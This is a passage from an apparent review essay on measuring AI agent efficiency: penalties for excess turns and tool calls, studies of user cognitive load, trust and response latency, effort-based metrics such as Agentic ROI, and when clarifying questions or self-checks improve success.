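Unlike a path ratio, the penalty depends on the number of excess steps, not their proportion. An agent that makes 5 calls against a reference of 4 has a path ratio of 0.80, as does one that makes 25 against a reference of 20. With the penalty that Han and colleagues fitted for calls, the first would score 0.88 and the second 0.54. The score is therefore harsh on long tasks, where an agent has more chances to exceed the reference.

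### Fitting the penalties

To find the two values of λ, the researchers had annotators compare pairs of successful attempts and choose the more efficient one or call a tie. The annotators saw the full transcripts and the task's background, but not the model names or the counts. The researchers collected 320 votes on 44 tasks and kept the other 14 tasks for testing.

They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a scale. It first gives each attempt a cost:

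C = a × excess calls + b × excess turns

The probability that an annotator prefers attempt i to attempt j depends on the difference between their costs:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(C(i) − C(j)))

If the costs are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises as attempt i's cost falls relative to attempt j's. The best fit to the actual votes, counting a tie as half a vote for each side, is a = 0.1235 and b = 0.2448. Since U = e^(−C) for a successful attempt, these convert to λ_tool = 0.8838 and λ_turn = 0.7829.

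An excess turn counts against a run about twice as much as an excess call, with a 90% interval of 1.40 to 2.96 for the ratio. On the invented task, run A scores 0.38 with four excess turns, and run B scores 0.37 with eight excess calls.

The fitted model also predicts that a single extra step has little effect on annotators' preferences. If two attempts differ only by one turn, it predicts that annotators will prefer the shorter one 56% of the time. With a difference of five turns, the figure is 77%. The corresponding figures for tool calls are 53% and 65%.

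### Three real rides

Han and colleagues describe three successful attempts that were inefficient in different ways.

| Ride | What went wrong | Excess calls | Excess turns | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a McDonald's (Ministral 3B) | Five searches for wrongly guessed places before the agent used the destination it had; repeated booking attempts | 18 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Airport pickup (Kimi K2.6) | Asked for the same address three more times, though the user had twice told it to handle the matter | 1 | 7 | 0.16 |
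| Three errands, then the airport (Qwen 3.7 Max) | Asked again for a flight number after the user told it to decide; cancelled and rebooked the first leg | 4 | 6 | 0.14 |

The score for the McDonald's ride is 0.8838^18 × 0.7829^0, or about 0.11. It is the lowest of the three, although this passenger had no extra turns and may have noticed only a delay. The order is also uncertain. If the penalty for an excess turn were more than about 2.4 times the penalty for an excess call, which is well within the interval, the McDonald's ride would have the best score.

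All three scores are close to zero, the score for a failed attempt. When an evaluator averages U over many attempts, nine successes like the McDonald's ride contribute about as much as one efficient success and eight failures. Most passengers would surely rather get all nine rides. The annotators never compared a success with a failure, so their votes can't justify this trade-off. PARADISE does estimate the trade-off, because task success is one of its predictors.

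### How well the score predicts people's choices

On the 14 tasks kept for testing, annotators picked a winner in 75 pairs, and the score agreed with them on 78.7%.

| Test pairs | Number | Score agrees with annotator |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 78.7% |
| Excess turns differ | 53 | 90.6% |
| – by 1 to 3 | 12 | 58.3% |
| – by more than 3 | 41 | 100% |
| Only tool calls differ | 22 | 50.0% |

The score is very good at picking the more efficient attempt when the other took four or more extra turns. When the difference was one to three turns, it was right on only 7 of 12 pairs, hardly better than guessing. That may be because annotators don't care much about such small differences, as the fitted model also implies, but 12 pairs are too few to tell.

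The test also gives little support for the two-to-one ratio in particular. Weighting excess calls and excess turns equally would get 77.3% of the pairs right, one pair fewer than the two-to-one ratio. Comparing turns first and using calls only to break ties would get 80.0% right, one pair more than the two-to-one ratio. The evidence for the ratio therefore comes mostly from the original 320 votes.

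When two attempts differed only in their number of tool calls, the annotator preferred the one with fewer calls 11 times and the one with more calls 11 times. A second annotator labelled 23 such pairs without seeing the earlier votes and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them, so the even split doesn't mean people couldn't tell the attempts apart. The score agreed with the two annotators on only 52.2% and 60.9% of these pairs. People evidently judge these attempts on something that the counts don't measure.

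Han and colleagues examined the 11 pairs that the score got wrong and concluded that the extra calls in every one were mainly useful checks. In one task, a passenger who wanted a non-smoking male driver changed the time of the ride. The attempt with 5 calls dropped the preference, while the one with 10 calls applied it again to both bookings. For a sightseeing trip with several stops, the annotator preferred the attempt with 28 calls to the one with 20, because 18 of the 28 checked travel times before the agent settled on a route. In the first example, the 5-call attempt arguably shouldn't have passed the success gate, since it dropped a preference the passenger had stated.

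The penalty for tool calls is an average over useful and useless calls. Annotators tended to prefer fewer calls on the 44 tasks used for fitting, but not on the test tasks. The test tasks have longer conversations, with more distractions and small talk, so checking with a tool call may be more useful there.

Tool counts matched an annotator's judgments better in a separate exercise. For each of 10 test tasks, an annotator sorted eight successful attempts into four levels of efficiency. The average rank correlation between these levels and the score was 0.49, and the correlation was positive for every task. Using excess tool calls alone gave 0.41. Some of the sets deliberately included large differences in tool use, which may be easier to judge than the differences in the pairs.

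### The effect on rankings

MiMo v2.5 Pro had the highest success rate of the 24 models, 87.4%, but ranked tenth on efficiency. Han and colleagues present this as the clearest sign that success and efficiency are different things. However, the success rate covers all 58 tasks, and the efficiency ranking only the 14 test tasks. To separate efficiency from success, we can divide a model's average U on those 14 tasks by its success rate on them, which gives the average score of its successful attempts.

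| Efficiency rank | Model | Success, 58 tasks | Success, 14 tasks | Average U, 14 tasks | Average U of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 88.1% | 0.705 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 78.6% | 0.637 | 0.81 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6% | 88.1% | 0.606 | 0.69 |
| 10 | MiMo v2.5 Pro | 87.4% | 78.6% | 0.590 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.2% | 76.2% | 0.443 | 0.58 |

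MiMo succeeded less often on the 14 tasks than on the whole set, which explains part of its low rank. Its successful attempts were more efficient than those of Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked just above it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are a better example because they had the same success rate on the same tasks, but the efficiency of their successful attempts differed by 11 points.

Small differences in rank mean little with so few tasks. The 90% interval for average U runs from 0.44 to 0.73 for MiMo and from 0.57 to 0.83 for first-placed GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash is the highest-ranked model whose interval doesn't overlap with GPT-5.5's. But Han and colleagues say Gemini, like MiMo, loses points mainly for extra tool calls. That penalty did no better than chance on the same 14 tasks, so Gemini may have lost points for checks that annotators would have approved.

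The researchers also ran every model without extended reasoning, because counting turns and tool calls doesn't measure the effort spent on reasoning. The ranking therefore doesn't show how the strongest models perform when run with extended reasoning, as they usually are.

### Readers and passengers

The annotators were Didi interns and employees reading transcripts, not passengers. They were told to judge only whether the agent took detours, and to ignore tone and politeness. So the weights reflect what a reader considers a detour, which may differ from what annoys a passenger. The annotators could also see every tool call, which a passenger could not. A passenger might be bothered by one slow search but not by eighteen quick ones. The PARADISE surveys are better evidence on this point, because the people who filled them in had taken part in the conversations.

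Most pairs also had only one annotator. The interval of 1.40 to 2.96 comes from resampling the votes, so it doesn't account for other people weighing turns and calls differently. Both annotators labelled 17 pairs that differed in number of turns, and they agreed on all 17, which suggests that people at least share a dislike of long conversations. But both were judging conversations about rides in one language, and Han and colleagues warn that the weights may reflect local expectations about service. People may also welcome an extra question when closing a bank account that they wouldn't want when booking a taxi.

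An evaluator could combine the strengths of the two methods by asking real users for their reactions at specific points in a conversation. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) partly does this by using feedback on individual turns from the people who had the conversations. It argues that a rating of a whole conversation can hide the few turns that decided whether the user was satisfied.

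## Do shorter, faster interactions reduce cognitive load and build trust?

τ-Knowledge says that extra turns increase cognitive load and reduce trust, but neither RideWay nor PARADISE measures those effects. RideWay's annotators judged which of two transcripts was more efficient, and PARADISE predicts how satisfied callers were. A person can be satisfied with a tiring conversation or trust an inefficient agent.

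Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured load or trust in people using language models, and their results only partly support the claim. People report a higher load when they have more work to do, but the number of turns is a poor measure of that work. The results on trust are mixed. Longer waits lowered trust in some experiments and made no measurable difference in another, and in one study people trusted an agent more when it sent them more messages.

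### Measuring cognitive load

The usual questionnaire for cognitive load is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a session, people rate six things, often from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Many researchers reverse the performance rating, so that a higher number always means a heavier load, and then average all six. Someone whose ratings are 60, 10, 40, 80, 50 and 30 has an overall load of 35, because the performance rating of 80 counts as 20.

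The questionnaire is quick, but it produces one rating for a whole session, so it doesn't show which turn was tiring. The rating also depends on how hard the task was, so scores are comparable only between people who did similar tasks.

Physiological signals can track cognitive load from moment to moment. Electroencephalography (EEG), for example, records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Researchers often divide the strength of theta waves at the front of the head by the strength of alpha waves further back, because this ratio tends to rise with mental effort. But the ratio doesn't distinguish thinking hard about an interesting question from struggling with an irritating one.

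*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) used physiological and behavioral signals to decide when a language model should offer help with web-based tasks. In an experiment with 32 people, this adaptive timing improved accuracy and workload ratings, and people accepted the help more often. So the load from an interruption depends partly on its timing, which a count of turns doesn't measure.

Some researchers infer cognitive load from completion time instead of measuring it. In *From Clicks to Conversations*, Wen, Kochhar and colleagues (2025) had 51 people do statistical analyses with a chatbot and with four conventional programs. They recorded completion time, accuracy, keystrokes and mouse movements. They assumed that time correlates directly with cognitive load, and presented the chatbot's better results as a sign that such tools reduce it.

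In *Measuring Usability* (2000), Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk had 87 people solve 20 information-retrieval tasks and found almost no correlation between how long people took and how good their solutions were. They recommended measuring effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately, unless studies in the same field had shown that one could stand in for another. The same caution applies to cognitive load, though it isn't one of their three measures.

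### Measuring trust, and whether it is warranted

In research on automation, trust usually means the attitude that an agent will help you achieve a goal when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Some studies measure it with a single statement, such as "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant", and others use several scales. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes a well-known division of trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, and points out that an agent can have ability without integrity. It may do excellent work and still take actions that the user never authorized.

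Researchers can also observe whether people accept an agent's advice, check it or override it. This avoids relying on self-reports, but the behavior can be ambiguous. Someone who accepts advice without checking it may trust the agent or may just be in a hurry.

None of these measures shows whether the trust is warranted. If an agent is often wrong, an evaluator should want people to trust it less. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) measures this by asking people whether they trust a particular result to be correct, then comparing their answer with the truth:

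Calibrated trust = 1 if the person trusts a correct result or distrusts an incorrect one, and 0 otherwise

The average of these values shows how often people were right about the agent. If half of an agent's results are correct, a person who trusts all of them or none of them scores 0.5.

### Moving the questions to an earlier stage

The largest reduction in turns comes from a study of only four people. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviews the user about a complex task and then writes a detailed prompt for a language model. Each person did a task, such as planning a 30-day trip, first without the system and then again with it. The average number of turns with the language model fell from 6.25 to 1.

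But this count leaves out the interview, in which the system asked an average of 36 questions over three to five rounds. If each round counts as a turn, the reduction is much smaller, and one person had more turns than before.

| Participant | Turns without the system | Turns with it, as published | Turns with it, including the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| P2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| P3 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
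| P4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 6.25 | 1 | 4.75 |

The system didn't save time either. Sessions averaged 44.0 minutes without it and 46.5 minutes with it, and only one of the four people was faster with it. But all four reported a lower cognitive load, and the average NASA-TLX score fell from 39.6 to 21.7. If this result held up, it would be a clear case of load falling while time stayed about the same.

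The EEG results were weaker. The theta-to-alpha ratio fell by 14% on average, but it rose for P3, who was planning a course on quantum computing and knew little about the subject. P3's NASA-TLX score still fell from 51.7 to 27.5. Sankar and colleagues suggest that the interview made P3 think harder, but in a way that felt productive. That's plausible, but P3 might also have rated the new system generously.

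The study had only four participants, so even a perfectly consistent result would occur by chance one time in eight on its statistical test. Everyone used the system second, after working on the same task. Sankar and colleagues say this order works against their system, but I expect practice to make the second session easier, which would favor it. They describe the study as exploratory, and it can't establish that fewer turns reduce cognitive load.

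### Asking better questions

*CollabLLM* (2025) offers better evidence. In its study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: an ordinary language model (Llama-3.1-8B), the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions, or CollabLLM, a version trained to choose replies that would help the conversation later on. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns.

People who used CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those who used the ordinary model and 15.6% less than those who used a model only told to ask questions. These figures imply that people using the model told to ask questions took about 6% longer than those using the ordinary model. About 57% of CollabLLM's users rated their document "very good", compared with 39% of the ordinary model's users.

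Ratings of the ordinary model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of both question-asking assistants rose as the conversation went on, so a longer conversation doesn't have to become more annoying. But the content of the questions mattered. One user of the instructed model complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over", and one CollabLLM user also had to repeat information. A count of turns doesn't distinguish this kind of backtracking from useful clarification.

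The study measured satisfaction and time, but not cognitive load or trust. Every group had the same minimum number of turns, so the study also can't show what happens when an assistant takes fewer. It does show that people can finish sooner and be more satisfied with an assistant that asks good questions.

### Involving people in every step

*Plan-Then-Execute* measured cognitive load and trust. Its 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card and booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they had to approve or correct each action, which gave four groups, ranging from no user involvement to involvement in both stages. Approving each action adds exchanges with the agent, so the experiment is a fairly direct test of how extra turns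 affect cognitive load and trust.

People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and involvement in the agent's actions affected ratings of effort and performance. Involvement had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the agent. These results support τ-Knowledge's claim about cognitive load but do not support its claim about trust.

Involvement didn't make trust better calibrated either. Three of the six original plans were correct and three had flaws, such as putting two currency trades into a step that could carry out only one. The published scores imply that people in the two groups that couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the correct plans and the flawed ones. The average calibration score for plans was 0.50, no better than trusting every plan without reading it.

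The extra work sometimes improved results. When people supervised the agent's actions in a trip-planning task, the success rate rose from about 5% to about 22%, because they could stop it from choosing the wrong itinerary. But people who edited plans that were already correct often made them worse. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% in the fully automatic group and 56% in the group involved in both stages.

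GPT-3.5 is now very old, and people might react differently to an agent that rarely makes mistakes. The results still show why evaluators need to compare trust ratings with the agent's performance. If fewer turns had raised trust in this agent, people would have trusted more of its flawed plans.

### One long message or several short ones

An agent can reduce its turns by putting more into each message. Suppose a bank agent needs to know why a customer is closing a card, whether it may pay off the balance, and which account to use. It could ask three short questions one at a time, or send one message that asks all three and explains the rules on fees and refunds. The single message saves two turns, but the customer has to read it, work out which parts need an answer, and remember the questions while writing a reply. If the customer misses one, the agent has to ask again.

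Whether an agent should ask its questions separately or together also depends on how long the user waits for each turn. At the median speeds in τ-Knowledge's terminal condition, two extra turns would add 42 seconds with Claude 4.5 Opus and more than six minutes with GPT-5.2. Separate questions make sense for a fast agent, but a slow one should probably combine them.

Some evidence suggests that long messages are tiring. In *Sighted by Default* (2025), blind and low-vision people compared three assistants that describe their surroundings. Participants rated the one that worked by separate requests and replies worse than the study's own assistant on all six NASA-TLX workload scales, and described its wordy answers as overwhelming. But with that assistant they also had to take each picture manually, so the length of the answers explains only part of the difference. The programmers in the Copilot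 study from the previous section were also less satisfied when replies were longer.

The closest test of this idea is in *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026). In a mock-up of a car, 45 people used a voice assistant for requests with several steps, such as finding a contact's address and planning a route with a charging stop. One version of the assistant acknowledged the request, worked in silence and then gave one comprehensive answer. The other announced its planned steps and reported each result as it went. The researchers scripted the replies and their timing, and everyone tried both versions, with and without a simple driving task.

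The updates made the assistant seem faster and more trustworthy, and slightly reduced cognitive load. The table shows each effect's size as the average difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. The last column converts this into the share of people who would favor the updates, assuming the differences are normally distributed.

| Measure | Effect of the updates | Implied share favoring updates |
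|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1.01 | 84% |
| User experience | 0.54 | 71% |
| Trust | 0.38 | 65% |
| Task load | −0.26 | 60% |

Every progress update is a message from the agent to the user, so an efficiency score that counts turns would penalize the version that people preferred. Unlike a clarifying question, an update doesn't need a reply. A benchmark should therefore count requests for the user's input separately from progress updates.

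The experiment doesn't show whether people liked the shorter messages or just disliked the silence, because message length and silence changed together. In interviews, people also said they would want fewer details once the assistant had proved reliable, and more again for unfamiliar or high-stakes requests. So the number of updates that helps a new user may irritate an experienced one.

*Sidekick* (2026) tested richer progress signals for people who work on one task while an agent uses a computer to do another. People found the richer signals more helpful for stepping in at the right time, and the signals didn't add to their cognitive burden. Trust was similar with and without them, so the car study's gain in trust may not carry over to other settings.

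### What waiting does

An agent can also take up a user's time without adding turns, by replying slowly. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, in which 240 people did three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o. Each person was assigned a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every reply began, and saw only a pulsing cursor while waiting.

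| Measure | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a delay | 27% | 66% | 82% |
| Thoughtfulness of replies, out of 7 | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Effect on NASA-TLX | none found | none found | none found |
| Effect on trust | none found | none found | none found |

The delay had no significant effect on trust or on any of the six NASA-TLX scales, including frustration. People rated the fastest replies as less thoughtful than the others, although the same model wrote them all. They also rated replies after 2 seconds as less useful than replies after 9 seconds. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking and 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive.

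These results don't show that waiting is harmless. People sent five or six prompts on average, so those with the longest delay spent about two minutes waiting in a session of roughly 25 minutes. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed small ones. The longest delay was also about a ninth of GPT-5.2's median turn time in τ-Knowledge, and no participant was dealing with an urgent problem such as a lost wallet.

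Twelve people said they had adapted to the delay, for example by putting more information into each prompt, and seven of them were in the 20-second group. The average number of prompts didn't change significantly, but more people might adapt this way if the waits were much longer. A slow agent could then seem efficient when measured by number of turns, because its users had done more of the work in advance.

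Other experiments have found that delays reduce trust. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays also made virtual agents seem slower and people less willing to continue. Most participants said they would use the fastest system, and they rejected the slowest. These participants seem to have compared agents with different delays, while each person in the study by Tan and colleagues experienced only one delay. People may find a 20-second wait normal if they haven't used an agent that answers in two seconds.

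How people judge a slow response may also depend on how hard they think the task is. Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) reported seven studies in *Slow Response Times Undermine Trust in Algorithmic (but Not Human) Predictions*. People judged slow predictions from an algorithm to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them. For predictions by humans, the effect reversed. They proposed that people think prediction is hard for humans but easy for computers, and so see taking time as a sign of care only in humans. People may see a chatbot that is writing or giving advice as more like the human in these studies, which would fit the ratings of thoughtfulness in the GPT-4o experiment.

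People may also value a wait more if they can see work being done. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Buell and Norton simulated travel and dating websites and found that people could prefer a slower site that showed the work being done to one that returned identical results instantly. The car study suggests something similar happens with agents, although its updates also contained useful information.

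People may trust two equally efficient agents differently. In the *CollabBench* (2026) user study, 15 people completed tasks with three versions of one small model. Two versions had extra training in collaboration, and both needed significantly fewer steps than the original. But participants described one of them as efficient but cold and rated it less trustworthy than the other, whose training had also rewarded emotional tone. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that reducing steps isn't enough to earn trust.

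### Two proposals for counting user effort

Although the evidence is mixed, there is a good argument for including the user's effort in evaluations, because two agents can produce equally good results while requiring very different amounts of work from the user. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen et al., 2025) proposes "collaborative effort scaling", which plots how useful an agent's work is against the effort the user has put in.

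They treat the user's effort as more than a cost. Someone analyzing data may not know what to ask until they have seen some early results, and a student who gets all the answers immediately may learn nothing. A good agent should therefore produce more value as the user puts in more effort, and make enough progress along the way that the user doesn't give up.

The framework has three main measures. Overall utility is the best result reached at any point, averaged over tasks. Refinement gain is the improvement from the first draft to that best result. Usability drop is the quality lost if the user quits after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress instead of continuing to the end.

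Shen and colleagues tried these measures on travel planning. GPT-4o played the user, and the number of rounds served as a proxy for effort. A one-stage agent could message the user at any time, while a two-stage agent had an extra step to decide whether to collaborate. The table shows plan quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Working alone | With the user, at the end | Loss if the user quits early |
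|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet, one-stage | 0.617 | 0.672 | 0.138 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet, two-stage | 0.617 | 0.665 | 0.232 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one-stage | 0.572 | 0.441 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two-stage | 0.572 | 0.637 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4o, one-stage | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o, two-stage | 0.518 | 0.492 | 0.194 |

The two versions of Claude 4.0 Sonnet finished with almost the same quality, but an impatient user would get a plan scoring 0.534 from the one-stage agent and 0.433 from the two-stage agent. Both are below the 0.617 the model scored without help. So collaborating with this model was worthwhile only for a user willing to persist, which a score based on final results would not show.

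These models are old, and the simulated user is a serious weakness for a framework about human effort. Nobody tested whether real people would give up at the same point. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared simulated and human customers of a shopping assistant and found that they took similar numbers of turns, but the humans reported higher satisfaction and trust. This suggests that a simulation can match the length of real conversations without matching how people feel about them.

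The number of rounds is also a crude measure of effort, for the same reason that the number of turns is. Shen and colleagues suggest adding up the text the user has to process, which would at least penalize an agent that puts everything into one very long message.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measure the user's effort in time. They argue that an agent is worth using only if it gives people a sufficient return, which they call Agentic ROI:

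Agentic ROI = max(Q_agent − Q₀, 0) × max(T₀ − T_agent, 0) / cost

Q_agent is the quality of the result with the agent, and Q₀ is the quality a person would achieve alone. T₀ is how long the person would take alone, and T_agent is the time they spend dealing with the agent, including writing prompts, answering questions and checking the result. Cost is the money spent running the agent.

Suppose a report would take you 30 minutes to write alone, with a quality of 0.6. An agent raises the quality to 0.8, needs 10 minutes of your time and costs $1. Its ROI is the quality gain times the minutes saved, divided by the cost, or 0.2 × 20 / 1 = 4. If the agent asks more questions that take another three minutes of your time and raise the quality to 0.85, the ROI becomes 0.25 × 17 / 1 = 4.25, so the questions were worth it. Extra tool calls affect the ROI mainly by raising the cost, unless they also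 improve the work.

Unlike counts of turns and tool calls, the formula includes checking time. It also explains why agents may not help much with quick tasks. Describing a meeting to an agent and answering its questions can take longer than adding the meeting to a calendar yourself.

But because the formula multiplies improvement in quality by time, an agent that does a task exactly as well as you would, in a tenth of the time, has an ROI of zero. Many people would gladly use such an agent. The formula also treats ten relaxed minutes and ten exhausting ones as equal, although Liu and colleagues present it as a way to account for cognitive load.

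A survey of 34 people who regularly use agents found a correlation of 0.95 between ROI and usability ratings. The evidence is limited because the correlation was calculated from averages for only five kinds of task, and the same people supplied the usability ratings and most of the inputs to the ROI formula. Respondents also said that moderate delays were acceptable if the results were good, partly because they could do other things in the meantime. That makes sense for someone who has delegated a research report, but less so for a customer waiting in a chat window.

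### Which links have evidence

The best-supported link is between the work an agent gives people and the load they report. *Plan-Then-Execute* tested this link with random assignment and a reasonably large sample. Unnecessary questions and corrections plausibly raise load more than useful ones do, as the complaints in *CollabLLM* suggest. But none of these studies varied the number of unnecessary turns while keeping the task, the waiting time and the final result the same. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, for example by having an agent ask some customers for their date of birth twice.

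The claim that extra turns reduce trust has less support. Approving an agent's actions didn't reduce trust, and progress updates raised it in the car study. Repeated questions might well reduce trust because they suggest that the agent isn't paying attention, but that applies to backtracking, not to turns in general. The effect of delays seems to depend on their length, what people expect and whether they can see any progress.

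There is even less evidence about hidden tool calls. None of these experiments varied only the number of hidden calls. If a call is invisible, takes no noticeable time and leaves the result and the price unchanged, it has no obvious way to affect the user's cognitive load or trust. Hidden calls can still matter through their consequences, such as when an extra check prevents a mistake or an unauthorized change causes one.

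Showing users the agent's searches gives them more to read, which could add to their cognitive load, but it can also reassure them that the agent is working. If people respond to visible effort as they did in Buell and Norton's experiments, they could trust an agent that displays a dozen pointless searches more than one that finds the answer in a single search, and that extra trust would be unwarranted.

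## When are extra turns and tool calls worth having?

The main objection to penalizing effort is that some extra steps prevent failures. An agent may take longer because it asks for missing information, checks its result, gets the user's permission or looks for a better option. If a score counts these steps as excess effort, an agent can raise its score by skipping them. Supporters of efficiency scores can answer that many extra steps don't help, and that a score can penalize those without discouraging useful ones.

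### Asking for missing information

A question is most useful when a request leaves out something the agent can't work out for itself. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 reports of software problems, removing details such as error messages. A coding agent then either worked from the short report alone or first questioned a simulated user who had the full one. Asking questions raised the success rate of all six models, by as much as 74% in relative terms. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

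The models averaged between 2.6 and 6.0 questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but they obtained almost the same amount of new information by the paper's measure. Claude read the code first and then asked for what it couldn't find there, whereas Qwen asked immediately, including about things it could have looked up. Claude's tool calls therefore saved the user time. Claude also took more steps when it could ask, 75 on average instead of 65, so scoring by step count alone would have favored the version that couldn't ask, even though it was less successful.

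The effect can be much larger when the request leaves out more. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. In the standard version, the agent questions a simulated client and then builds the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every test.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions allowed during coding | Complete requirements supplied |
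|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

The agents could ask as many questions as they liked. The saved conversations contain 4,418 questions, or about five per task if they all come from the main runs of the nine models tested. But by the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. These agents probably asked too few questions, and a turn penalty would have encouraged them to ask even fewer.

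Both models did worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused the client's new answers with assumptions they had already built into the code. Laban and colleagues found a similar problem in models that answer before they have all the details.

However, some gaps only become visible once work has started. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of these problems when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The best time to ask therefore seems to be after exploring but before building anything.

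The same benchmark shows how much an agent's success rate can drop when it doesn't ask for missing information. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86%. When information was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it, they solved 39% and 5%. About 55% of each model's questions were relevant, but Claude resolved 61% of the information gaps and Codex only 14%. These rates imply that Claude asked roughly four questions per task and Codex one, if each relevant question resolved a different gap.

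This doesn't mean agents should ask as many questions as possible. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had different models write questions about 250 incomplete bug reports. A simulated user answered the questions, and the same coding agent then attempted every repair.

| Source of questions | Questions per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
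| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Same model, trained without a reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| Full report supplied | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model did as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. It asked more often about error messages, the kind of detail most closely associated with success. When trained without the reward for questions that a user could answer, it asked nearly as many questions but gained almost nothing. These results support the view that agents can ask fewer questions without failing more often, but they don't support penalizing turns. Each model sent all its questions together before the repair began, so counting turns would not have distinguished five questions from three, or useful questions from useless ones.

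Trinh and colleagues use a score that penalizes questions only if they are irrelevant. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that were relevant and the share of gaps the agent resolved. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them with four relevant questions. It scores 80% if it asked five questions in total and 14.5% if it asked 50. This works because the researchers know every gap in advance. In a real conversation, an evaluator would first have to judge which questions were relevant, which is as hard as labeling useful tool calls.

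Forcing an agent to ask doesn't guarantee useful questions either. For *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote 74 web tasks in the words of different invented users, who sometimes left out requirements. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its average completion score on these requests went from 0.434 to 0.421. In the main experiment, nine models asked 609 questions, and only 24% of them concerned an omitted requirement. Asking could also help less here than in the freelance jobs. Of the cases where a rewritten request lowered the score, only 17% came solely from requirements the user never mentioned. In 60%, the agent had worked on what the user asked for and still got something wrong.

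*iPrefBench* (2026) tested a moderate version of the same idea on agents that operate phones. Adding a clarification phase led the agents to ask more questions and succeed at more tasks, but a smaller share of their questions were necessary.

### Checking the result

Agents that check their work succeed more often, though the checks may not be the only reason. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts of agent runs on three benchmarks for explicit checks, such as writing a test or comparing search results. Runs with a check were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed than runs without one, depending on the benchmark.

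This is a correlation, and an agent can check a result only after it has one, so runs that got stuck early would mostly fall into the group without checks. The researchers also found that runs in which the agent fixed one of its own errors were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed. Part of that difference arises because the comparison counts only successful fixes. But a plain count of backtracking would penalize these runs for making the correction.

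Removing the check from an otherwise identical agent gives better evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, built a web-search agent that compares each proposed answer with every condition in the question, then accepts the answer, keeps investigating or tries another approach. Without this step, accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard research questions, fell from 18.7% to 15.4%. On two smaller sets it fell by 1.4 and 1.0 points, or only about four and two questions. The check also determines where the agent searches next, so some of the benefit may come from better planning rather than catching wrong answers.

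A simple reminder to check can also help somewhat. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025), whenever a web agent said it had finished, the harness prompted it to think again. The agent changed its action about a quarter of the time. Its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%, a gain of about three tasks in a test of 62. Making the model reason longer before each action, or choose among several proposed actions, used a similar amount of computing or more but raised the success rate by less than three percentage points. Shen and colleagues think the reminder worked better because the agent went back to the website and got new information.

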